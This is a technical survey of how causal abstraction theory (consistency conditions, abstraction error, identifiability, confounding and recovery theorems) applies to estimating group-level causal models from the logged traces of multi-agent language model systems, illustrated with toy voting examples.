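# Estimating causal abstractions of collective behaviour from the traces of large language model agents

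## Agent traces, causal models and what counts as a faithful abstraction

A large language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it reads a prompt, writes a message or calls a tool, reads the result, and continues. Several agents can work as a group, dividing up a task, criticising one another's drafts or voting on a decision. The software that runs them usually records an agent trace, which is the sequence of their prompts, messages, tool calls and observations. A run is one complete, independently started execution of the group.

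A single run can produce thousands of recorded steps, but most people who open the log have a much narrower question. They may want to know whether the group would still have approved the faulty code if the reviewer had had stricter instructions, or whether it would have agreed sooner with fewer members. These questions are about the effects of a change, so answering them takes a causal model. The hope behind causal abstraction is that a small model is enough, with a few variables that describe the group, such as the number of agents in favour, and that correctly predict the effects of changes. The practical question is whether we can estimate such a model from logs.

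In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) argue that causal inference has to become central to the study of groups of language model agents, because some group behaviour cannot be explained by the behaviour of any single member. They identify interference as the main obstacle. Each agent's actions affect the others, which violates the usual assumption that treating one unit does not affect the rest. The theory below is older than language model agents and grew out of examples like gases, elections and the climate. Few studies have yet applied it from end to end to agent traces.

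### What a trace records and what it leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) treats a trace as a graph of events: decisions by an orchestrator (the agent that hands out work), the creation of sub-agents, messages, tool calls, the summaries that sub-agents return, and the steps that merge several outputs into one. Each event has an agent, a role and some content. Edges mark dependencies, as when a tool call depends on the decision that authorised it. An orchestrator may create more agents during a run; Zhang cites Moonshot's figures for its Kimi K2.6 system of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps. Shared memory belongs in the trace too, because an agent that writes a note in a common file influences any agent that reads it later, even if they exchange no messages.

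Tools for reading traces impose their own formats. *TraceSIR* (2026) sorts each step into thought, action and observation, and shortens whatever is too long. *AgentTrace* (2026) builds a graph from execution logs, with edges for sequence, communication and data dependency, so that an engineer can trace a failure back to its source. These edges mark paths along which information could have travelled, but they do not measure how much the outcome would have changed if a message had been different. A summary that suits a human reader may also omit the phrase that another agent reacted to.

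Logs often omit some influences on the agents. A provider may withhold a model's intermediate reasoning or return only a summary. It can also update a model's weights without changing the model's name. Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls how random the word choices are, may be in a configuration file that nobody kept. A web page may change between two runs, or a person may edit a shared document.

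### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a rule for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. In the standard version, the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, use the usual definition of an intervention, written $do(X = x)$, which replaces the rule for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other rule unchanged. This removes the arrows into $X$ and keeps the arrows out of it. An ordinary statistical model describes one distribution, but Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a structural causal model describes a family of them, one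 for each intervention.

Language model agents fit this framework fairly well. Their weights normally stay fixed during a run, so other agents can affect an agent only through the text in its context. The message that agent $a$ writes at step $t$ is then a function of that text $h_t$ and of sampling noise: $m_t = f_a(h_t, \varepsilon_t)$. Numbering the steps also removes causal loops, because agents that influence each other always do so at a later step. The causal model of the individual agents and their messages is the low-level model. An experimenter can intervene on it by overwriting a message with fixed text, or by changing the function $f_a$, for instance with new standing instructions or a different language model.

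Observing a value and setting it can give quite different answers. Suppose two agents read the same briefing and then vote without talking to each other. In half of the runs the briefing is persuasive and each agent votes yes with probability 0.9; in the other half the probability is 0.1. In the log, agent 2 votes yes in 82% of the runs in which agent 1 does, against 50% overall. It looks like influence. But if the experimenter overwrites agent 1's vote with a yes, agent 2 still votes yes half the time:

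$$P(A_2 = 1 \mid A_1 = 1) = 0.82, \qquad P(A_2 = 1 \mid do(A_1 = 1)) = 0.5.$$

The briefing is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together without either affecting the other.

Gaps in a trace matter for the same reason. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if no intervention acts on certain variables in a loop-free model, one can delete them without losing causal information about the rest. But deleting a common cause generally leaves its effects with dependent noise. So omitting an agent's private reasoning from the log does no harm if the agent uses it for one message and then discards it, because the reasoning becomes part of the function and noise that generate that message. If unlogged reasoning stays in the agent's context for later turns, it is a hidden common cause of everything the agent writes afterwards. An unrecorded change of model version halfway through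 a batch of runs is a hidden common cause for all the agents that use the model.

### The consistency condition

A high-level model is another structural causal model, with fewer variables, which describe the group. Two mappings tie it to the low-level model. The value mapping $\tau$ turns low-level values into values of the high-level variables, for example by counting yes votes. The intervention mapping $\omega$ says which high-level intervention a low-level one amounts to. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one when

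$$\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big) = P_H^{do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in } \mathcal{I}.$$

Here $L$ and $H$ mark the low and high levels, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of low-level interventions under consideration, and $\tau(P)$ is the distribution obtained by drawing a low-level outcome from $P$ and summarising it. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) explains the equation as a comparison of two ways to get a distribution over group-level outcomes. One is to intervene on the agents, let them run and summarise what they did. The other is to translate the intervention into group terms and compute the distribution from the high-level model. If the two distributions agree for every intervention in $\mathcal{I}$, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one.

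The set $\mathcal{I}$ normally includes the empty intervention, which leaves the group alone. In that case the equation requires only that the high-level model reproduce the summarised logs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls this requirement observational consistency, and uses a version of the full equation to decide when a group counts as a single collective agent. A good fit to ordinary logs therefore checks the equation only for the empty intervention.

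Whether a high-level model is exact depends on which interventions $\mathcal{I}$ contains. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 voters decide on a proposition, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. This model is exact if the campaign can only choose advertisements. If the campaign can also set voter 3's vote to yes, it is unclear which high-level intervention that corresponds to. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) reuses the example for constructive abstraction, which it describes as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of abstraction. Constructive abstraction sorts the low-level variables into separate clusters and computes each high-level variable from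 one cluster.

An analyst who is free to choose $\omega$ can also make a bad model pass, even by accident. Suppose there are two agents, the first always votes yes, and the high-level model contains only the number of yes votes. Fixing agent 2's vote to no gives a count of 1, so it seems to match "set the count to 1". Fixing both votes to no matches "set the count to 0". All the distributions agree. But the second low-level intervention just adds one more fixed vote to the first, while the two high-level interventions contradict each other. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring $\omega$ to preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention only adds to another, the corresponding high-level interventions must be related in the same way.

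Beckers and Halpern go further and derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. A low-level intervention fixes some variables while the others can take any value, and $\tau$ maps each of the resulting states to a high-level state. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, the intervention corresponds to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no high-level counterpart and is left out of the comparison. They also object that an exact transformation may hold only because of a convenient noise distribution, and their stricter notion of abstraction requires the two models to agree under every setting of the noise.

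### Three agents and a vote

Three agents vote yes or no on a proposal. A coordinator, perhaps another language model, reads the votes and accepts or rejects the proposal. The high-level variable $S$ counts the yes votes. There are eight possible settings of the votes but only four values of $S$. One setting gives $S=0$, three give $S=1$, three give $S=2$ and one gives $S=3$.

Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, fixing all three votes amounts to setting $S$. Fixing only agent 1's vote to yes does not, since the count could still be one, two or three. The test therefore fixes all three votes in each of the eight possible ways. $S$ passes if a lone yes leads to acceptance with the same probability, say 0.5, whichever agent casts it, and the three possible pairs of yes votes also share one probability, because the count alone then determines the probability of acceptance.

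Now suppose a lone yes from agent 1 leads to acceptance with probability 0.9, perhaps because the coordinator defers to it as lead reviewer, while a lone yes from agent 2 or agent 3 does so with probability 0.3. "Set $S$ to 1" then has no single effect, so $S$ fails as a faithful abstraction. An analyst could still compute an acceptance rate for the runs with one yes vote, but the result would depend on which agents cast those votes. If agent 1 cast 80% of the lone yes votes in the log, the rate is 0.78. If it cast 10% of them, the rate is 0.36. Both rates correctly describe their logs, but neither can be used to predict the effect of the next intervention.

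Medicine has a well-known case of the same failure. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to adding together LDL, which does harm, and HDL, which protects, so that two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes a case where the total is a good causal variable because the two parts act alike, and the outcome depends on them only through their sum, plus noise.

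Let $n$ agents hold numerical positions in round one, and let each of $m$ agents in round two adopt a weighted sum of those positions plus noise. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that the two round averages form an exact high-level model, for interventions that set every position in a round at once, if every round-one agent has the same total influence $a$, summed over all the round-two agents. One agent may sway a single listener strongly while another sways everyone a little, provided the totals match. The round-two average then rises by $an/m$ for each unit increase in the round-one average. (The 2017 paper prints the slope as $a/m$; Beckers and Halpern restate the result with the missing $n$.) There is no particular reason to expect language model agents to combine opinions linearly, so the theorem is most useful for showing that an average can fail as a high-level variable when agents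 have unequal total influence.

The failing vote count has two remedies. One is a finer summary, which keeps agent 1's vote as its own variable and counts only the other two. The other is a narrower set of interventions. Suppose the experimenter can change only the wording of an instruction that all three agents read and the coordinator does not. Suppose also that the agents vote independently and that, under any given wording, all three have the same probability of saying yes. A lone yes then comes from each agent a third of the time whatever the wording, so acceptance given $S = 1$ always has probability $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5$. The same averaging applies to pairs of yes votes, so $S$ passes with the same biased coordinator. Beckers and Halpern distrust convenient distributions like this one. If agent 1 used a model that said yes more readily than the others, the probability given $S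 = 1$ would no longer stay at 0.5.

### Measuring the error

Exact agreement is rare. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, take approximation to be the normal condition of science: the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases and extraordinarily useful all the same. The abstraction error says how far a high-level model misses, as a distance between its prediction and the summarised low-level result. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, use the worst case, which in the notation above is

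$$e = \max_{i \in \mathcal{I}} D\Big(\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big),\; P_H^{do(\omega(i))}\Big).$$

$D$ can be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The alternative is to average over interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues use the mean squared error over interventions drawn from a fixed distribution, and say that the right notion of approximation depends on the context.

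The choice changes which model ranks best. In the failing example, the high-level model must assign a single acceptance probability to $S = 1$, but the three low-level interventions give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The errors below use the absolute difference between probabilities as the distance.

| Prediction for "set S to 1" | Worst case | Average, three agents equally often | Average, agent 1 in 80% of cases |
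|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Someone who needs to limit the worst-case error would choose 0.6, which is wrong by 0.3 every time. If they instead expected the lone yes to come from each agent equally often, they would choose 0.3 and accept a large error whenever it came from agent 1. An abstraction error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the interventions, their weights and the distance used to compute it.

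Zennaro and colleagues show that even when an abstraction is exact, meaning its error is zero, the best action at the low level may not be the best at the high level. Suppose a group of coding agents fixes ten bugs in 20% of runs under prompt A and three bugs in 50% of runs under prompt B, and none in the other runs. A high-level model that records only whether the group fixed any bugs can be exact for both prompts, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.5. By that measure prompt B is better, but prompt A fixes more bugs on average, two per run against 1.5. The model leaves out the number of bugs fixed, which is what the user cared about.

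### Checking, fitting and discovering

The difficulty of the estimation problem depends on how much of the abstraction is already specified. The easiest task is to check a fully specified one, with its high-level variables, its high-level model and both mappings. The group itself can serve as the low-level model, since nobody can write down the function that a language model computes in any useful form. As Ferrarotti and colleagues note, researchers can manipulate prompts and replay interactions, which is rarely possible with human groups. For each intervention in $\mathcal{I}$, researchers start fresh runs, summarise them and compare the result with the prediction. Three voters have only eight settings, but thirty have about a billion, so in practice researchers test a sample of interventions. The largest error in that sample can understate but not overstate the worst case over all interventions.

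Fitting the mappings is harder. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues imagine two laboratories that study lung cancer, one with variables for smoking, tar deposits and cancer, the other with only smoking and cancer. The laboratories agree on which variables correspond but do not know how the values translate. When values are discrete, the number of candidate mappings is finite but grows very fast. There are 40,824 ways to map the eight settings of three votes onto a four-valued variable so that every value occurs. The interventions also share mappings, so an adjustment that improves one prediction may worsen another. Their method replaces the all-or-nothing assignments with continuous weights and uses gradient descent to adjust them for all the interventions at once. They tested it on synthetic models and on small datasets about coating electric vehicle batteries, from laboratories in France and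 the UK. They did not test it on language model agents, and it assumes that both causal models are known.

Discovering the high-level variables is the hardest task, and working from a large set of raw traces usually requires it. The standard example of success comes from climate science. Beckers and colleagues describe work by Chalupka and others, who started from wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations in the equatorial Pacific and looked for one variable to summarise each. They required that setting the wind variable have a well-defined effect on the temperature variable, regardless of which actual winds produced that setting. One state of the learned temperature variable turned out to correspond to El Niño. The predictions were approximate, and the result relied on the assumption that wind drives sea temperature, which has some support from climate science.

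Defining exactness does not settle which variables to use either, since Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations of one model. Agent traces are easier to analyse than the Pacific climate data in one respect, because a message cannot affect anything that came before it and so the direction of influence is mostly known. But it is much harder to get variables from them. The climate data are numbers at fixed places, whereas a trace is text of varying length from a varying number of agents. Somebody has to turn that text into symbols, across what *ATLAS* (2026) calls the vocabulary gap, before there are any variables to summarise.

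## What traces alone can identify

A causal quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates identification from statistical inference, which deals with samples of limited size. Collecting more agent runs therefore improves inference but cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. The standard way to prove that a quantity is not identifiable is to find two causal models that give it different values but generate exactly the same distribution of recorded data, so that no analysis of the logs can distinguish them. This method follows from the definition of identifiability in Shalizi and Thomas (2010), *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

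### The case for traces

Researchers can sometimes see everything a language model agent had in its context before it acted, whereas they never see everything a person knew. An agent's reply depends on the text in its context, the model's weights and sampling noise. Suppose the log contains the whole context, the weights stay the same, and the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. Then no unrecorded variable can influence both the context and the reply, so the replies that follow a context in the logs have the same distribution as the replies an experimenter would get by supplying that context.

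The argument extends from one step to a whole run. Let $h_t$ be the text available at step $t$, and count the results of tool calls as messages. If the reviewer's message at step $s$ had been $c$, the probability of any run that contains $c$ at that step would be

$$P\big(m_1,\dots,m_T \mid do(m_s = c)\big) = \prod_{t \neq s} P(m_t \mid h_t).$$

The analyst drops the reviewer's factor and keeps all the others, which come from the logs. In principle, then, the analyst can use a complete log to answer questions about overwritten messages without running an experiment.

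Traces have two more advantages over most data on human groups. First, a complete record of an agent's context shows which messages the agent could not have read, so the analyst can rule out direct influence from those messages. Second, runs that start separately and share no memory are independent copies of the whole group. Shalizi and Thomas remark that the algorithms they know of for detecting hidden common causes rely on independent cases, which a social network lacks because its members affect one another. A developer may have ten thousand runs of the same team. A public platform where agents post to each other is closer to a human social network, since the whole platform amounts to one run.

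But the formula works only if the contexts that the intervention would produce also occur in the logs. If every run used the same standing instructions, even an infinite archive would contain no information about different ones. Contexts that could occur almost never occur twice. Twenty earlier messages with ten possible versions each make $10^{20}$ histories, and real messages have far more than ten versions. Unlimited data would cover all these histories, but no real archive will, so in practice every estimate pools different contexts and assumes the differences do not matter.

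*Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) starts its theory from this kind of assumption. It obtains statistical repetition from symmetries, which are changes to a data point's position that leave the mechanism behind it the same. In one example, a production process repeats every three steps, so an analyst can compare a step with the one three steps later. For agents, the equivalent would be a claim that a reviewer responds to an objection the same way whether it arrives third or fifth, or whether its sender is named Alice or Bob. Such claims are about how a particular model behaves and can be false.

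Incomplete logs weaken the case further, since unlogged reasoning or an unrecorded model update can act as a hidden common cause. Moving to the group level is a bigger problem than either, and it arises even when the log is complete. Conditioning on an agent's context gives the same result as setting it only because the context contains everything the agent read. A group-level analysis replaces the contexts with a few variables, such as a vote count, and so discards information it needed to hold fixed.

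### Common causes that look like influence

In the earlier example, two agents vote without communicating after a shared briefing has pushed both towards yes or both towards no. Both vote yes in 41% of runs, both vote no in another 41%, and each of the two possible split votes occurs in 9%. Agent 2 therefore votes yes in 82% of the runs in which agent 1 votes yes, and in 18% of the runs in which agent 1 votes no.

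A different group with no briefing would produce the same four percentages if agent 1 voted at random and agent 2 read that vote and copied it with probability 0.82. In this group, overwriting agent 1's no with a yes raises agent 2's probability of voting yes from 0.18 to 0.82, whereas in the original group it changes nothing. The effect of one vote on the other is therefore not identifiable from a log of votes alone.

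An analyst with the full trace can avoid inferring this false influence. Sorting the runs by briefing reveals that, after the persuasive briefing, agent 2 votes yes 90% of the time whatever agent 1 does. The analyst can also see from the context log that agent 2 never received agent 1's vote. The false influence therefore appears only if nobody logged the briefing, or if the analyst kept the votes and discarded the briefing.

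*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for cases like this, in which people with social ties share an environment that affects them both. It distinguishes them from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In its example of homophily, two students become friends because both have recently had an injury, and the injuries also change their weight. An observer might then wrongly think that weight gain had spread from one friend to the other.

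Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the range of explanations with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have imitated Joey. They may have become friends because both like thrills. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge if Ian is imitating him, but not if thrill-seeking or the collapsing bridge explains both jumps.

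The proof that observation cannot separate influence from homophily starts with a hidden trait that affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Suppose Joey and Ian are friends. Joey's past behaviour is evidence about his own trait, which is evidence about Ian's because they are friends. Ian's trait affects what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him. The association remains after controlling for Ian's own past behaviour. It also remains after adding a third person, letting the friendships change over time or assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear.

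The effect becomes identifiable if the researcher can observe either the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects the choice of friends. An engineered team can meet this condition. Usually a program decides who talks to whom, or an orchestrator does, based on text in its context. If the log includes the program's rule and the orchestrator's context, the researcher knows everything that shaped the ties. On an open platform, agents may choose whom to follow because of private instructions that no outsider can read. Latent homophily is then as serious a problem as it is among people, and perhaps harder to guess at.

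Detailed records of other characteristics do not necessarily help. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and others of how an online service spread among the users of an instant messaging network. The study matched users on 46 characteristics to separate influence from similarity. If an unrecorded characteristic affected both friendship and adoption, its effect would still be counted as influence.

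Another method uses one-sided ties. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared environment should affect both alike. Christakis and Fowler used this asymmetry to study obesity. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network without any influence and found the asymmetry anyway. It can arise if people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them, and if the relation between trait and behaviour varies with the trait's value. Both conditions seem likely on a platform where a few prominent agents have many followers.

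A more promising idea, credited to Elwert and Christakis, is to compare the suspected influencer with a third party who is similar to the agent in the same way but could not have influenced it. The third party's apparent influence measures the confounding, and any apparent influence the suspected influencer has beyond that is presumably real. Such third parties are easy to find because context logs show whose messages an agent never received, but the logs cannot show that they are similar to the agent in the same way as the suspected influencer.

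The opposite mistake is also possible. Shalizi and Thomas show that when behaviour spreads among similar people, a trait with no effect on the behaviour can become a strong predictor of it. If agents that run on the same language model mostly talk to each other, and a phrase happens to catch on in one cluster, the language model will appear to cause the phrase in the log.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found a difficulty that remains even when there are no hidden common causes. He asks whether a person's behaviour depends on the average behaviour of a group that includes the person. In agent terms, let $y$ be the confidence that an agent expresses, $x$ its team, and $z$ how strongly its instructions urge confidence. Leaving out a constant, Manski's linear model is

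$$E(y \mid x, z) = \beta\, E(y \mid x) + \gamma z,$$

where $\beta$ is the influence of the team's average confidence and $\gamma$ the direct effect of the instructions. But the team's average is itself a product of the same equation. Averaging over the team and solving gives $E(y \mid x) = \gamma E(z \mid x)/(1-\beta)$, provided $\beta \neq 1$, so that

$$E(y \mid x, z) = \gamma z + \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta}\,E(z \mid x).$$

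If every member of a team gets the same instructions, $z$ equals the team average and the two terms merge into one slope, $\gamma/(1-\beta)$. A slope of 2 fits $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 2$, where agents ignore each other, as well as it fits $\beta = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, where three quarters of the effect of rewriting the team's instructions comes through the other agents. Manski calls this the reflection problem, because the group average summarises the same behaviour it is supposed to explain.

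Perfectly balanced teams do not help either, because if all teams have the same average instructions, the second term is constant and $\beta$ has no visible effect on the slopes. Identification requires instructions that vary within teams and averages that vary between teams. Even then, the calculation assumes that agents respond to their teammates' confidence and not directly to their teammates' instructions, which they may be able to read.

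Message-level traces avoid much of the reflection problem, because an agent's second message responds to messages that already exist. The problem returns when the analyst replaces the sequence of messages with one average per run. Manski also showed that a researcher who does not know which group people refer to cannot infer it from their behaviour. Context logs help with this because they record whose messages each agent read, at least where the platform keeps that information.

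### Summaries that mix different interventions

A summary can be causally misleading even if the log is complete. In the three-agent vote, the coordinator defers to agent 1, so the acceptance rate at $S = 1$ is 78% if agent 1 casts 80% of the lone yes votes and 42% if it casts 20% of them. Unlimited runs would give either rate exactly, but neither would be the effect of setting $S$ to 1, because "setting $S$ to 1" does not specify whose vote to change.

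Spirtes and Scheines (2004) studied ambiguous manipulations of this kind and inspired an example in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024). The example simplifies the cholesterol case by making HDL and LDL each either high or low. In this artificial system, the sum of LDL and HDL has an ambiguous effect on disease, but LDL minus HDL does not, because disease is equally likely when both are high and when both are low.

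Under what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, two low-level states that the value mapping sends to the same high-level value must have the same downstream effects at the high level, for every setting of the noise. They prove that a fully consistent high-level model exists exactly when this condition holds, up to equivalence between models that agree on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

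In the vote example, an analyst can check the condition from traces if the log records who voted and nothing else confounds the comparison. Splitting the runs with $S = 1$ by voter gives 0.9 for one agent and 0.3 for the others. Free text is harder because the analyst has to know which distinction to look for. Two objections that both count as "disagreement" may differ in tone, length or the evidence they cite, and the next agent may respond to any of these. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, without information about the mechanisms, the only grouping of values guaranteed to satisfy the condition is the one that merges nothing, so no compression of text is guaranteed to be safe without assumptions.

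Merging states can also create confounding. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two insurance companies. Each sells two cheap plans, one that pays 90% of claims and one that pays 10%, and an expensive plan that also pays 90%. The company affects a claim only through the plan. The first company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, and the second does the reverse. If an analyst merges the cheap plans into one category, the company seems to affect claims directly, because customers with a "cheap plan" have a 74% chance of payment at the first company and a 26% chance at the second.

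The same thing can happen with the vote. Suppose agent 1 casts 80% of the lone yes votes on security tasks and 20% of those on other tasks. The coordinator reads only the votes, so the type of task has no direct effect on its decision. But a log that keeps only the task type, $S$ and the outcome will show the coordinator accepting 78% of security proposals with one yes vote and 42% of other proposals with one yes vote. An analyst could easily, and wrongly, conclude that the coordinator is more lenient about security.

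Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give rules for correcting the high-level graph. Any cause of a lossy variable needs an extra arrow to that variable's effects, for example from the task to the coordinator's decision. If the lossy variable has two effects, the graph needs a hidden common cause between them, because both may depend on the detail that the summary left out. If a hidden cause links the lossy variable to something else, the lossy variable and its own effects become confounded too. An analyst who only relabels the nodes of the original system's graph will miss all of these connections.

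### Different causal graphs, same data

Several causal graphs can imply the same observed distribution. Suppose we know, for each run, whether the briefing was clear, whether the agents agreed early, and whether the answer was correct. In one graph, a clear briefing causes early agreement, which causes a correct answer. Reversing both arrows gives a second graph, and making early agreement the cause of both other variables gives a third. The only testable implication of each graph is that the briefing and the answer are independent given early agreement, so any distribution that fits one graph fits the others. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. A graph in which the briefing and the answer both cause early agreement is distinguishable from these three, because the two causes would be independent overall but generally dependent among runs with the same level of agreement.

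The order of events rules out two of the three equivalent graphs, because the briefing comes before the discussion and the answer comes after it. Among individual messages, timestamps show the direction of nearly every arrow. But group-level variables often have no clear order. A run's average confidence and its total disagreement each combine early and late messages, and each may affect the other during the run. If so, an arrow in either direction would be wrong. Measuring confidence and disagreement separately in each round restores the order but adds more variables.

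Order is not enough to identify an effect when there is a hidden common cause, as the copied vote and the shared briefing showed. Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 paper gives an example that also involves a summary variable. Patients can take two doses of a drug, and only wealthy patients benefit from taking both. Wealthy patients are also more likely to take both. Researchers in the example merge the doses into one variable, full treatment or not, and leave out wealth as irrelevant. Among patients who take the full treatment, 85% recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone were given it.

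The paper then constructs two high-level models that have the same correct graph, including the hidden common cause, and that reproduce the summarised data perfectly. Universal treatment leads to 95% recovery in one model and 29% in the other. In the data, 34% of patients get the full treatment, and 29% of all patients get it and recover. The data don't show what the full treatment would have done for the remaining 66%. Total recovery would be 95% if all of them would have recovered with it, and 29% if none would have.

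Adding wealth back to the model makes the effect identifiable. With full treatment, 10% of poorer patients and 90% of wealthy ones recover. Each group is half of the population, so the overall recovery rate is the correct 50%. The observations of treatment and recovery are the same as before, but the summary now keeps the variable that the analyst needs to hold fixed.

This is one instance of a general result that Xia and Bareinboim also state. A high-level model that matches the summarised observations will almost never match the summarised effects of interventions, unless further assumptions restrict it. A more flexible model or a lower training loss does not change this, and the assumptions have to come from something other than the model's fit to the observations.

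### Theorems that recover an abstraction

The positive results differ in how much the researcher must know in advance. Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 theorem requires a grouping of the low-level variables, a value mapping that satisfies the abstract invariance condition, and a causal graph over the groups that marks where hidden common causes may exist. The researcher doesn't need to know the low-level graph. Under these conditions, the data determine a low-level causal effect exactly when the summarised data and the group-level graph determine its high-level counterpart. The researcher can therefore do the whole identification analysis on a few group-level variables, using standard methods.

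They also turn the theorem into an algorithm. It trains two neural networks that are consistent with the graph and fit the same summarised data, one to maximise the effect of interest and the other to minimise it. If both give the same value, that value is the effect. Otherwise, as with the 95% and the 29%, the algorithm reports failure. If optimisation is perfect and every combination of values has positive probability, the algorithm identifies exactly the effects that are identifiable.

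The theorem applies to purely observational data, and agent traces can supply much of the graph. Message order gives the directions of the arrows, and context logs justify leaving arrows out. The researcher still has to mark possible hidden causes wherever the log is incomplete. The groups must also not form a loop. If the agents take turns, "everything agent 1 wrote" and "everything agent 2 wrote" can't be used as groups, since each would be a cause of the other. Grouping by agent and round avoids this. Abstract invariance is the hardest condition to meet. A trace can sometimes refute it, but no amount of ordinary logging can establish it for free text.

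The 2025 extension removes that condition. It defines ambiguous interventions by convention, so that "set $S$ to 1" means choosing among the corresponding low-level settings with the probabilities they would naturally have, given the causes of $S$. On security tasks, agent 1 would cast the lone yes 80% of the time, and the effect would be 0.78. If half of the tasks concern security, the average effect over both types of task would be 0.60. Identification again reduces to the standard problem, now on the graph with the extra arrows and hidden causes.

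Traces can supply the natural proportions and, if the log is good, the causes on which they depend. The researcher also has to know which variables are lossy in a way that matters, and each connection added to the graph can make some effect unidentifiable. The 0.60 is correct only for a policy that leaves the choice of voter to the usual process. An engineer who plans to make agent 1 vote yes needs 0.9, and would have to go back to the individual votes to find it.

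*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) gives a method for cases where neither the grouping nor the high-level graph is known. It learns both levels and the mapping between them from observational data, under the strong assumptions that all relationships are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian (it doesn't follow a bell curve), and there are no hidden common causes. Non-Gaussian noise helps distinguish graphs that would otherwise be equivalent. Regressing the effect on the cause leaves residuals that are independent of the cause, but regressing the cause on the effect generally leaves residuals that depend on the effect. The method also needs a small set of cases measured at both levels.

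For agent traces, that last requirement might be the easiest to satisfy, since people could read a few hundred runs and score the group-level variables by hand. Linearity is much less plausible, because a yes-or-no vote is generally not a linear function of its causes and a reply to an argument has no obvious numerical scale.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use no high-level measurements. They assume that the low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors, and that each factor is an exact function of the variables that feed it. A group of agents could have this structure. For example, if a program keeps several running tallies, and the agents add to the tallies and see nothing else of each other's work, then each tally is a factor. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over the factors alone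 is a causal abstraction of the low-level model for any noise distribution. This answers Beckers and Halpern's objection to abstractions that depend on a convenient distribution.

Recovering the factors from data takes more assumptions. There must be no hidden common causes, and no causal effects that cancel exactly and so look like independence. At least two variables must feed each factor. An earlier result of Lopez and others shows that these conditions narrow the set of equivalent low-level graphs to a single graph. Each factor also needs two anchors, one variable that feeds only that factor and one that depends only on it. In the example, each tally would need one agent that contributes only to it and another that reads only it. The connections of the factors are then unique, apart from their numbering. The factors' values are determined only up to a reversible recoding, or up to a change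 of scale and origin if the mechanisms are linear.

Saulus and colleagues tested the method on synthetic systems of 16 to 128 variables with known factors. When the mechanisms into the factors, out of them or both were linear, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. When neither set of mechanisms was linear, it fell to 0.63. This drop is unsurprising because the theory then allows arbitrary recodings of the factors, which can lower the correlation. They trained on a mixture of observations and interventions, so we cannot tell from these results how well the method would work on ordinary logs alone.

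Most agent systems would violate some of the assumptions. A tally computed by a program is an exact function of its inputs, but a summary written by a language model adds noise of its own. A shared briefing is a hidden common cause unless it is included as a variable. The method also requires the same variables in every run, which is difficult if an orchestrator creates a different number of agents each time.

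To use any of these methods on text, a researcher might train an encoder that turns each agent's messages into a block of numbers. Training the encoder again would produce different numbers for the same messages. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows which changes of this sort are harmless for abstractions that compute each high-level variable from one block. A reversible change preserves all such abstractions if and only if it recodes each block separately and then possibly rearranges the coordinates.

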